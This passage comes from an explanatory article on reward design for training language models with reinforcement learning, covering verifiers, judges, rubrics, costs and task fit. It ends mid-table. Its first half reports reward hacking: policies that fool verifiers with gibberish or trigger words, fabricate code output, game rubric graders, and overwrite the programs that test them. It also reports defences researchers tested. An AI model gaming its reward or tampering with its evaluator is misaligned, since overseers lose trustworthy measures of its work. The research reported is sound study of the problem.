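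Huang's team then built a hybrid that, like *TinyV*, uses a language model to recheck only the responses that the rule rejected. This second verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. The revised paper reports an average of 55.0 on six benchmarks with the rule alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The first version reported a larger gain, from 55.1 to 58.3. The difference between versions may come from AMC 2023, a small benchmark that the revision scores over 32 attempts per problem.

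A more accurate second verifier should help further. The table compares four second verifiers on the responses that the rule rejected. The fifth column gives the average success rate of 13 types of fake answer, such as a single symbol, random characters or an unsupported claim to be correct.

| Second verifier | Writes out its reasoning | Precision | Recall | Fooled by fake answers | Hacking in training |
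|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no fine-tuning | Yes | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | None found |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model fine-tuned | Yes | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | From about step 450 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | None found |
| xVerify-3B, fine-tuned | No | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | None found |

Fine-tuning the first model made it more accurate, but the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version. At about step 450 the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's judgement of the same policy's responses did not. The policy had begun to submit single symbols or long strings of gibberish as answers, and its benchmark scores then collapsed. The collapse is easy to miss in the results from the paper's first version, which list the best point of each run and so give the hacked run an average of 58.1, almost level with the best hybrid.

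The same verifier failed on two other datasets. The columns below show the result after training with each reward.

| Training data and test | Before training | Rule | Rule with general-verifier | Rule with R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1, six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

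On the science questions, the policy performed slightly worse after training with the hacked verifier than before. The general-verifier is also fine-tuned and writes out its reasoning, but it beat the rule on both datasets, so these results don't show that every verifier of this type fails.

Huang and colleagues call xVerify "discriminative" because it gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. It is still a language model that outputs words, not a scalar model with a scoring head. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at the steps reported, and the policy's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9 at step 50 to 21.7 at step 550. xVerify may have resisted hacking because it writes no reasoning for the policy to disrupt. But this was a single run, and xVerify also differs from the hacked verifier in size and training data.

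The fake-answer tests are only a rough guide to what happens in training. The verifier that the policy hacked accepted gibberish 10.6% of the time. The model it came from accepted gibberish twice as often, but the policy never hacked it. Results also vary between tests. Huang's fake answers fooled Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time on average, but in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols and generic opening phrases fooled it 66.8% of the time.

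### When an error becomes a habit

A weakness in the scorer matters only if the policy finds it and the reward reinforces it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding known faults to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, so a program could always compute the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B and tracked the faulty checker's reward and the true accuracy.

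| Fault in the checker | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Learns more slowly, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Stops using the mark, then learns normally |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls below its normal accuracy |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls, at 64.3% in the reported result |
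| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses, to 0.6% |

With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi, who give the figures for the two words.

The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Soon almost every response earned full reward, so the rewards could drive little further improvement. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never executed and made up its output. The checker rewarded the made-up number, and during training this way of answering replaced the arithmetic that would have produced the right one.

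The initial error rate didn't predict any of this, and the policy could collapse even when the checker wrongly approved very few answers at the start. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer only stalled the policy, while a checker that accepted them on one side caused a collapse despite a lower error rate. A likely reason is that a policy that makes small mistakes is still safest aiming at the true answer when near misses on both sides are accepted, but does better aiming towards the accepted side when only one is.

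Egashira and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy depends on the product of how often the policy produces the trigger before training and how much more reward responses earn with the trigger than without it. One trigger that worked only half the time never became common, because a policy that solves most problems without it would lose reward by relying on it.

This explains why random errors are usually less harmful. They occur regardless of what a response contains, so no habit can make them more likely, and correct responses still earn more on average as long as *J* stays positive. Random errors can still do harm, though. OLMo3-7B finished at a lower accuracy when half of all correct answers were rejected at random.

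The policy also doesn't learn to exploit every systematic error. When a researcher trained a policy on Python tasks with incomplete tests, the tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2. The inflation didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy benefited from the gaps in the tests without learning to exploit them more often.

### Judges and rubric graders

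Policies have also found outputs that ordinary language-model judges wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as a correct answer. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the policies settled into this behavior within about 170 steps.

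More accurate judges work better as rewards, but the improvement is only roughly proportional to their accuracy. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on fixed responses, but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

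Rubrics break a judgement into smaller questions, which might be harder to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions in runs that were identical except for the grader, which was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies, which played no part in training, regraded the responses.

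Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and measured what share of these new credits all three panel members rejected. This measure isolates what the policy has recently learned. It probably understates the problem, because it counts only unanimous rejections.

| Run | Wrong approvals before training, share of all verdicts | New credits that the panel rejected |
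|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medical, strong grader | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak grader | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong grader | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the policy trained with the weak grader was mostly learning to score well with that grader. The same pattern appeared with medical policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed the difference. The policy with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end.

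The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial answers (36%).** The criterion asks for two things, such as a drug and its dose, and the grader accepts one.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The grader infers a claim that the response never made.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The response mentions the right topic but not the specific point.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

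A better grader also can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the original model, but Gupta and Joshi report that judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that grading responses on whether they include particular things encourages long responses packed with claims, though their evidence is a correlation.

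The judges used to measure the damage can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges fooled the stronger judge meant to evaluate them and won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. The panel of three and the check on HealthBench make this less likely in Mahmoud's study but don't rule it out.

### Programs that check the wrong thing

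A deterministic program can have the same weakness as a judge if it tests for something that usually, but not always, accompanies success. Helff and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, studied logic puzzles in which the policy must find a general rule from examples. A puzzle might show ten trains, some of them eastbound, and ask what the eastbound ones have in common. The checker applies the proposed rule to the trains and rewards the policy if every train gets the right label. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains passes without identifying anything they have in common.

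Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list labels instead of stating a general rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In a training run with this checker, the reward and true performance began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a scale of 10. The checker followed its specification, since the labels were all correct, but the specification wrongly treated correct labels as proof of a general rule.

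A checker is much easier to exploit if the policy can edit it. In an experiment where the policy could overwrite the program that tested its answers, two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Six other models first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

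Simple optimisation can find a faulty rule's weak points. Ray had a small program search through templates for answers to arithmetic problems, guided only by the reward. When the checker accepted the right number anywhere in the response, the search reached an average reward of 0.97, but a strict checker would have accepted only 15% of the final answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and it accepted 76% of the final answers. The experiment shows that the lenient reward favours answers the strict checker would reject. It didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't show how quickly a real policy would find them.

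### Defences that researchers have tested in training

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The best results came from closing a known loophole. For the logic puzzles, Helff's team also tested each proposed rule on a puzzle with the same structure but different names. A real rule passes this test, but a list of the original trains fails. With this test, the gap between reward and true performance stayed near zero.

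Researchers can also fine-tune a judge on examples of the tricks that fool it. One team did this and cut the average number of wrong approvals per run from 655 to 42, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other inputs that the improved judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so a policy trained for longer might find them too.

Occasional access to a perfect checker helped less than might be expected. In Egashira's arithmetic task, using the checker on every tenth step only delayed training that would otherwise have stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

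Another defence uses the policy's internal activity to detect cheating. Researchers found a direction in the network's hidden states that tracked cheating, and reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it. When they tested this on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in a setup where it could overwrite its own evaluator, cheating fell from 99.9% of responses to 24.9%. The share of coding problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, but it still cheated more often than it succeeded.

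Developers who can't prevent reward hacking can try to stop training before it does much harm. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and compare how likely those responses are with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. Within each run, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The signal can't detect a faulty rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the one it was given.

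### How far the claim that rules are unhackable holds up

The claims that a policy can't hack exact matching or trick a compiler are too broad. The logic checker was an exact, deterministic program, and the policy hacked it. A compiler runs code faithfully, but the reward depends on tests that someone wrote and that the policy may be able to overwrite. Formal proofs similarly depend on how well someone wrote the statements to be proved. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements so badly formulated that proving them means little.

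A policy has few wrong approvals to exploit when a program it can't alter compares a short final answer with a correct key. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the rule-based reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement throughout training. The policy can learn little from such a checker's errors except which formats to avoid. This can have odd results, but it doesn't cause wrong answers to be rewarded. In Egashira's study, for example, a policy answered in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

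DeepSeek's reason for preferring rules, that they are harder to hack than neural reward models, is therefore sound for mathematics with short answers. It applies less well to other tasks, where a rule often has to test a proxy for the real goal. xVerify and the general-verifier also resisted hacking in Huang's runs, so this resistance is not unique to rules. Those runs trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for hundreds of steps, and a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, could still find errors that this one missed.

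## What each kind of reward costs

Developers need labels, reference texts or tests to build a reward, and compute each time they use it to score a response. A reward can require a lot of preparation but little compute, or the reverse. BLEU takes milliseconds to compute but needs a reference text for every prompt. A reward model can score responses to new prompts without further preparation, but it occupies a GPU while it does so.

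### Labels for a reward model

Most of the cost of building a reward model is for human labour. If annotators need five minutes per preference pair, labelling 50,000 pairs, roughly the number of human-labelled pairs in Nvidia's recipe, takes about 4,200 hours. Training an 8-billion-parameter model is quick by comparison. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 to compute the score and 4 to work out how to change the weights. If each pair contains two 1,000-token responses, one pass through the data takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 13 hours on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

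The five minutes per pair is an assumption, but even at one minute the labelling would take more than 800 hours. Hurrying the annotators could also make the labels less useful, since the Skywork team's human labels helped far more when annotators followed a slower protocol.

Papers often call preference data expensive without giving a price. Chang and colleagues argue that collecting references is generally cheaper than collecting human preferences and training a large reward model, but they give prices only for the references. Developers can avoid paying for preference collection and training by downloading a public reward model, as Chang's team did for their comparison.

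### References, rules and tests

References are very cheap if a language model writes them. The table includes Chang's prices, Jiang and colleagues' estimate for preparing their keyword and style checks, and a repair cost that Gupta and Joshi report.

| Item | Quantity | Total | Each |
|---|---|---|---|
| References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50,000 | $237.00 | 0.47 cents |
| References from o4-mini | 50,000 | $92.40 | 0.18 cents |
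| References from DeepSeek-V3 | 50,000 | $23.08 | 0.05 cents |
| Keyword and style checks from GPT-4o-mini, with two extra references per prompt | 10,000 prompts | $21.36 | 0.21 cents |
| Automated repair of exploitable coding tasks | 9 tasks | $3.60 | 40 cents |

In Chang's experiments, Claude's more expensive references led to a slightly lower benchmark average than o4-mini's (42.4 against 42.9). BLEU worked best on the hardest tenth of the prompts, and finding those requires a reference for every prompt. A developer who had to buy every reference would therefore pay ten times the listed price for each prompt used in training.

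A comprehensive set of rules takes a long time to write and requires knowledge of the subject, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the revised version of their verifier study. But one set of rules can serve every problem of the same type, and good open libraries exist for mathematics. The answer key takes separate work. Even when answers come with the problems, someone should check them. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and in 62% of a sample of database-query problems.

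Tests need checking too. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the service Amazon uses to run code during reinforcement learning. Before training on a set of software issues, they confirm that each task's tests accept the known correct patch and reject an empty one. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours per task on a small container, or 30 to 70 hours for 500 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the check caught two tasks whose tests accepted an empty patch.

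Developers can also repair only the worst test suites. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers sampled 16 programs per task to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

### A worked example: scoring eight responses

The compute needed to run a reward depends on how much text a model has to process. A language model needs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a scorer with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. To score a group of eight responses with 1,000 tokens each, a scalar model of this size reads the 8,000 tokens once, which takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations.

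A judge that compares every pair makes 28 comparisons. If it reads two responses and writes a 1,000-token judgement each time, it processes 28 × 3,000 = 84,000 tokens, 10.5 times as many. The table adds other ways of using a judge, including the eight anchors and eight votes that Wang and colleagues used in their ranking methods. Its token counts leave out the prompt and the judge's instructions.

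| Scorer | Judgements | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations, relative to scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | none | 8,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Critique and score for each response | 8 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56,000 | 28,000 | 10.5 |
| Each response against eight anchors | 64 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 24 |
| All pairs, eight votes each | 224 | 448,000 | 224,000 | 84 |

An 8-billion-parameter policy needs 2 operations per parameter to generate each token and about 6 to train on it. Together, these are four times what the scalar model needs to process the token, so using the scalar model adds about a quarter to the operations in a training step. Judging all pairs instead more than triples the total.

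### Why writing is slower than reading

The operation count is the same for a token the model writes as for one it reads, but writing usually takes longer. A model can read 1,000 tokens in parallel, so the GPU can use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. The model writes tokens one at a time, because each depends on the last, so the GPU has to fetch all the weights again for each one.

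At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy 16 gigabytes. A GPU that moves 2 terabytes per second needs 8 milliseconds to fetch them for each token it generates, so writing a 1,000-token judgement takes about 8 seconds. Reading 1,000 tokens requires the same number of operations but takes only 0.16 seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Working on many judgements together reduces the difference, because each fetch can then serve all of them. In the example, the judge could write all 28 judgements in roughly the same 8 seconds. Reading the pairs would take another 9 seconds, so the total would be 17 seconds, about 13 times the scalar model's 1.3. This ratio is close to the 10.5 expected from the operation count. For a judge that works on one response at a time, the ratio would be much further from 10.5.

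Jiang and colleagues paid $0.15 per million tokens read by GPT-4o-mini and $0.60 per million written. At those prices, judging every pair in a group of eight responses costs 2.5 cents, 21 times as much as reading the eight responses once. One pass through 10,000 prompts would cost about $250, more than ten times what Jiang's team spent preparing their checks for the same number of prompts.

### What caching saves

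When several calls to a model begin with the same text, the model can process that text once, store the intermediate results and reuse them. In the 28 comparisons, only eight different responses can come first, so the judge needs to process at most 8,000 tokens in first position instead of 28,000. It still has to process the second response in every pair, because that response's hidden states depend on the text before it. The total falls from 84,000 tokens to at most 64,000, which is eight times the scalar model's total.

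Caching saves more when the judge votes repeatedly on the same pair. The judge can then read both responses once and write eight judgements, which reduces 672,000 tokens to at most 260,000. The judge writes nearly all of the remaining tokens, and caching can't reduce those. A scalar model benefits mainly when prompts are long. If a 4,000-token document precedes each of the eight responses, caching the document cuts the tokens read from 40,000 to 12,000.

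The stored results for Llama-3.1-8B take about 0.13 megabytes of memory per token, or roughly a gigabyte for eight responses of 1,000 tokens, in addition to the 16 gigabytes for the weights. Demands like this can make larger scorers impractical. Chang's team tested a 27-billion-parameter reward model on fixed responses but had too little computing power to train a policy with it.

### Measured scoring times

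Chang and colleagues report that BLEU is up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They timed each scorer on a single response and averaged the times over 100 runs. The reward model took 39 milliseconds, and the fastest BLEU program took 0.8. The BLEU program they used in training took 4.8 milliseconds, so it was only about eight times faster than the reward model.

Such ratios are a poor guide to how long a training run takes. Each of Chang's main runs scored 40,000 responses (eight for each of 5,000 prompts). Scoring them one at a time would take 26 minutes with the reward model and about 3 minutes with the BLEU program used in training. Scoring them in batches would reduce the reward model's time.

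Jiang and colleagues timed whole training steps, using a 3-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs. A step with random rewards, which need almost no computation, took 121.6 seconds. The table shows how much time each reward added, along with two measurements of small models that recheck the answers a rule rejects.

| Reward | Baseline | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Random rewards | 0.67% |
| Keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | Random rewards | 0.71% |
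| Rubric judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Random rewards | 6.05% |
| Policy's probability of the reference | Random rewards | 6.43% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | Random rewards | 8.28% |
| Rule plus *TinyV*'s 1.5-billion-parameter verifier | Rule alone | 6% |
| Rule plus Huang's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier | Rule alone | 25.7% |

The reward model added 10 seconds per step, much less than its size suggests. By operation count, an 8-billion-parameter scorer should increase the computation for a 3-billion-parameter policy by about half, even allowing for the KL penalty's reference model. But the scorer only processes finished text, while the policy spends much of each step generating it. Some of the 10 seconds may not be scoring time, since the reward model also led to longer responses. The rubric judge's figure leaves out the per-token fees that Jiang's team paid OpenAI, whose computers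 did the judging.

The two fallback verifiers are the same size, but Huang's took about four times as much extra time, probably in large part because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. *TinyV* describes an alternative to its own verifier as less practical for training because the alternative takes longer to generate its output. The extra time also depends on how many of the policy's responses the rule rejects. If the rule rejects 80% of responses early in training and 30% later, the number of rechecks falls by more than half.

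### Running tests can take longer than a learned judge

A test suite needs no learned model, but it can be the slowest kind of reward. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the training of 14-billion-parameter policies on 32 GPUs. Running code in a sandbox took 13% of each step, compared with 7% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 5% for rules that check mathematics. Generating the responses took 66% to 72%. If generation were twice as fast and nothing else changed, the sandbox's share would rise to 19%.

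Scoring each response as soon as it is ready, while the policy is still writing others, keeps much of this time from delaying training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, reports that setting up sandboxes and running tests take little time on average but occasionally take much longer. When every response must have a reward before the next update, one slow test suite can hold up the whole batch. *Code-A1* (2026) prevents this by stopping each program after 10 seconds, although this also stops correct programs that need longer.

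Yan and colleagues measured grading time on larger tasks, in which an agent edits a software repository and the grader runs the project's tests in a separate container. The trainer updated the policy as responses arrived, so a grading delay slowed training only if an update was waiting for that response. They therefore traced those responses. Running the tests took 8% to 11% of the training step with one test suite and 38% with two. Getting a fresh container for the tests took another 4.5% to 6.8%.

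Keeping containers ready cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. But the team had to reserve about 2.5 times as much processor time, and training was not clearly faster in three pairs of runs.

Yan and colleagues estimate that the containers, including those in which the agents work, cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. The greater expense is GPU time, if the GPUs sit idle waiting for test results.

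### What reuse changes

A reward model can score responses to any number of new prompts, while each new prompt needs its own reference, answer or tests. How much this favours the reward model depends on who writes the references. If a person needs 15 minutes for each one, they could write about 17,000 in the 4,200 hours spent on the preference pairs, so labelling pairs takes less work only when there are more prompts than that. If a language model prepares the checks at Jiang's price, checks for a million prompts cost about $2,100, and the reward model's advantage largely disappears.

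Reusing a scorer also spreads out the compute used to train it, but each new response still takes compute to score. Training the 8-billion-parameter scorer in the example took as many operations as scoring 300,000 responses. A run with 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each reaches 300,000 responses during its fourth pass through the data.

References and tests can be reused when developers train a new policy, because an answer that was right for the old policy is still right. A reward model may need new labels when policies write responses unlike those it was trained on. Tests also need some upkeep, because their results can depend on the computer that runs them. When Yan's team tested the 500 known correct patches for SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, the results changed for 15 patches, 11 of them when the team blocked outgoing internet traffic.

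## Which tasks suit which reward, and how the two are combined

A reward that is easy to compute helps only if it measures what the task requires, so the choice between a learned scorer and a rule depends mainly on the task.

| Task | Reward the evidence favours | Reason | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with short answers | Rule-based checker | Nearly everything it accepts is correct, so there is little to exploit | Answers with many equivalent forms, where a model-based verifier can rescue correct ones |
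| Code | Tests, some of them hidden | Running a program shows whether it works | Weak tests, and qualities such as readability |
| Explicit format instructions | Rule combined with a learned score | A program can count words or paragraphs exactly | A rule alone gives bad writing full reward |
| Science questions with free-form answers | Model-based verifier that has the known answer | Rules reject too many correct answers | The policy learns to fool some verifiers |
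| Open conversation | Reward model or generative judge | There is no single answer to check | Keyword and style checks can compete where good references exist |
| Creative writing | Generative judge, with human examples | Rules can't assess tone or originality | The policy may learn the judge's taste instead of writing well |
| Summarisation | Reward model trained on human comparisons | Word overlap stops tracking quality as summaries improve | Optimising too hard against the reward model makes summaries worse |
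| Translation | Learned metric plus BLEU | The sum improves both meaning and wording | The learned metric alone often scores higher on meaning |
| Safety refusals | Reward model | Whether to refuse depends on what the request means | A biased reward model can teach the policy to refuse harmless requests |

The evidence is strongest for mathematics, science and general requests, where several teams trained the same policy with different rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, compared two kinds of verifier on science and mathematics questions over 450 training steps on an internal model. Model-based verifiers beat the rule-based Math-Verify library by 2.0% on average. For code, creative writing and safety refusals, the table is based on developers' practice and on what each scorer can measure.

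### Summaries: ROUGE against a learned reward

Early work on training summarizers with reinforcement learning often used ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, as the reward. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that it was poor at identifying the ones people liked. A reward learned from the ratings did better, and policies trained on it wrote summaries that people rated significantly higher than those of the best existing systems.

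In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained scalar reward models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used best-of-N sampling to optimise either ROUGE or a reward model. As N grew, summary quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy's weights, so the experiment compares the scorers directly, but it doesn't show how well a policy trained with PPO to optimise ROUGE would summarise.

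ROUGE also became less useful as the policy improved. It matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but for pairs from a policy trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The reward models still matched human preferences on 62% of the pairs from that policy. Policies have improved much more since 2020, so ROUGE is unlikely to have become more reliable.

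With PPO and a reward model, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries that people preferred to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Policies trained against an earlier version of the reward model with strong KL penalties wrote better summaries than before training. As the penalties got weaker, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The larger reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

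Newer results that rely on ROUGE are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) rewards a response for agreeing with the policy's other responses, much as a majority vote does for short answers. This raised a Llama model's ROUGE score on summaries from 0.362 to 0.410. Letting the policy judge itself lowered the score to 0.254, below the 0.329 from random rewards. Rewarding agreement favours common wording, which is likely to overlap with a reference summary, so only human ratings could show whether the summaries got better.

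### Translation: BLEU against a learned metric

Translation researchers use learned metrics as well as BLEU. COMET and related metrics are neural networks trained on people's judgements of translations. One of them, COMETKiwi, takes only the source text and the translation as input, so it needs no reference translation.

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of metric as rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese. A response in the wrong format received −3, while one in the right format received 1 plus its BLEU score, its COMETKiwi score or both, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

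The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. XCOMET, a third metric, took no part in the rewards.

| Metric in the reward | BLEU, into Chinese | COMETKiwi, into Chinese | XCOMET, into Chinese | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 86.1 |
| Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 86.2 |

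Training on BLEU raised BLEU by nine points but hardly changed XCOMET in one translation direction and lowered it in the other. Training on COMETKiwi greatly improved XCOMET for translation into Chinese but lowered BLEU by eight points. Training on the sum of the two kept all of the BLEU gain but lost some of the XCOMET gain. On three language pairs that were not in the training data, the average XCOMET score was 76.6 with BLEU, 82.4 with COMETKiwi and 82.0 with both. Qwen's ordinary chat model of the same size scored 78.5, so training on BLEU alone seems to have generalised badly.

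XCOMET is a learned metric like COMETKiwi and may share some of its errors, so human ratings would be a stronger test. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), a more recent translation study, has a similar problem. It trained a policy on COMET and language-model judges, but supervised models had the highest BLEU scores. The paper explains that BLEU can penalize valid paraphrases, so it gives COMET and the judges more weight. That is reasonable, but the policy was trained on the same kinds of scorer, so it could also score well by exploiting them.

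Scoring each translation separately may be another weakness. According to *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), Yang and colleagues found that separate scores don't capture fine differences in quality, and proposed a reward model that judges the whole group of translations together. Ranking responses within a group also worked better in experiments with chat models.

### Code, creative writing and refusals

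Developers largely agree that rules and tests suit code. StepFun rewards it with rule-based checks, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rules and test cases as effective for any task that is easy to verify. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive programming from the prompts for their preference training because they expected the reward model to be less reliable there than rules and tests. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, but they report no matching figure for code.

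Creative writing has no comparable check. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, training only on model-written responses tends to produce wordy, formulaic, recognisably "model-like" text. The model's developers therefore include responses by expert human writers as examples of style. High scores from a judge are weak evidence of good writing, since policies have learned to win creative-writing comparisons by fooling the judge.

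A learned scorer can take the meaning of a request into account when judging a refusal. A program that only looked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would also reward a policy for refusing to explain how to kill weeds. Nvidia's preference training covers harmlessness, and its 72-billion-parameter reward model ranked 93.9% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 90.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

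### Routing and fallbacks

The simplest way to combine rewards is to send each prompt to the scorer that suits it. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains agents for many kinds of task, uses information stored with each task to choose a rule, a rubric or both. Routing works well with GRPO because GRPO normalises the rewards for each prompt, which removes any difference in scale between the scorers.

Another option is to check responses with a rule first and have a language model recheck the ones the rule rejects, as *TinyV* and Huang's hybrid do. The language model recovers some correct answers but also approves some wrong ones, and which effect matters more depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose the rule rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and the language model accepts 80% of the correct answers it rechecks and 4% of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 responses to a prompt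 are correct, rechecking recovers 40 correct answers and approves 20 wrong ones, but if only a tenth are correct, it recovers 8 and approves 36.

| Correct responses out of 100 | Correct answers rescued | Wrong answers approved | Training signal, rule alone | Training signal, with recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The training signal here is the gap between the GRPO advantages of correct and wrong responses, as a share of the gap a perfect checker would give. The recheck strengthens the signal on the easier prompt but weakens it on the harder one, so it may be worth rechecking only prompts the policy solves fairly often.

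*AgentOmnia* has a narrower fallback, using a language model only if the rule fails to run, not if it runs and rejects the response. This would have been enough for the cascade in Xin's audit, which never rejected a correct answer that it could parse, but it wouldn't help a checker that rejects 1/2 because of a full stop.

Developers also have other ways to handle scorer failures. GLM-5's developers discard a response if its sandbox crashed. If more than half the group's responses are still valid, they replace the discarded ones with copies of valid ones. Otherwise they drop the whole group. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how a computer environment will respond, gives a reward of 0 when its judge fails to return a valid score. This is simpler, but it penalises the policy for the judge's failure.

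### Weighted sums and gates

A weighted sum and a gate can both combine a rule with a learned score, but they differ in how they treat a response that breaks the rule. For example, suppose a judge rates the quality of four responses to the prompt "Summarise this article in at most 100 words" from 0 to 5, and a rule gives each response 5 points for obeying the limit and 0 for breaking it.

The sum uses the weights from *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates learning materials:

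reward = 0.6 × judge's score + 0.4 × rule's score

The gate is the formula that Wang and colleagues used for instructions that a program can check:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the response passes the rule, and 0 if it fails

Here z is the response's learned score, normalised within the group as in GRPO, and σ, the function used in the Bradley-Terry loss, converts z to a number between 0 and 1.

| Response | Judge's score | Rule | Sum | Gate | Advantage, sum | Advantage, gate |
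|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: excellent, 130 words | 5 | Fails | 3.0 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.99 |
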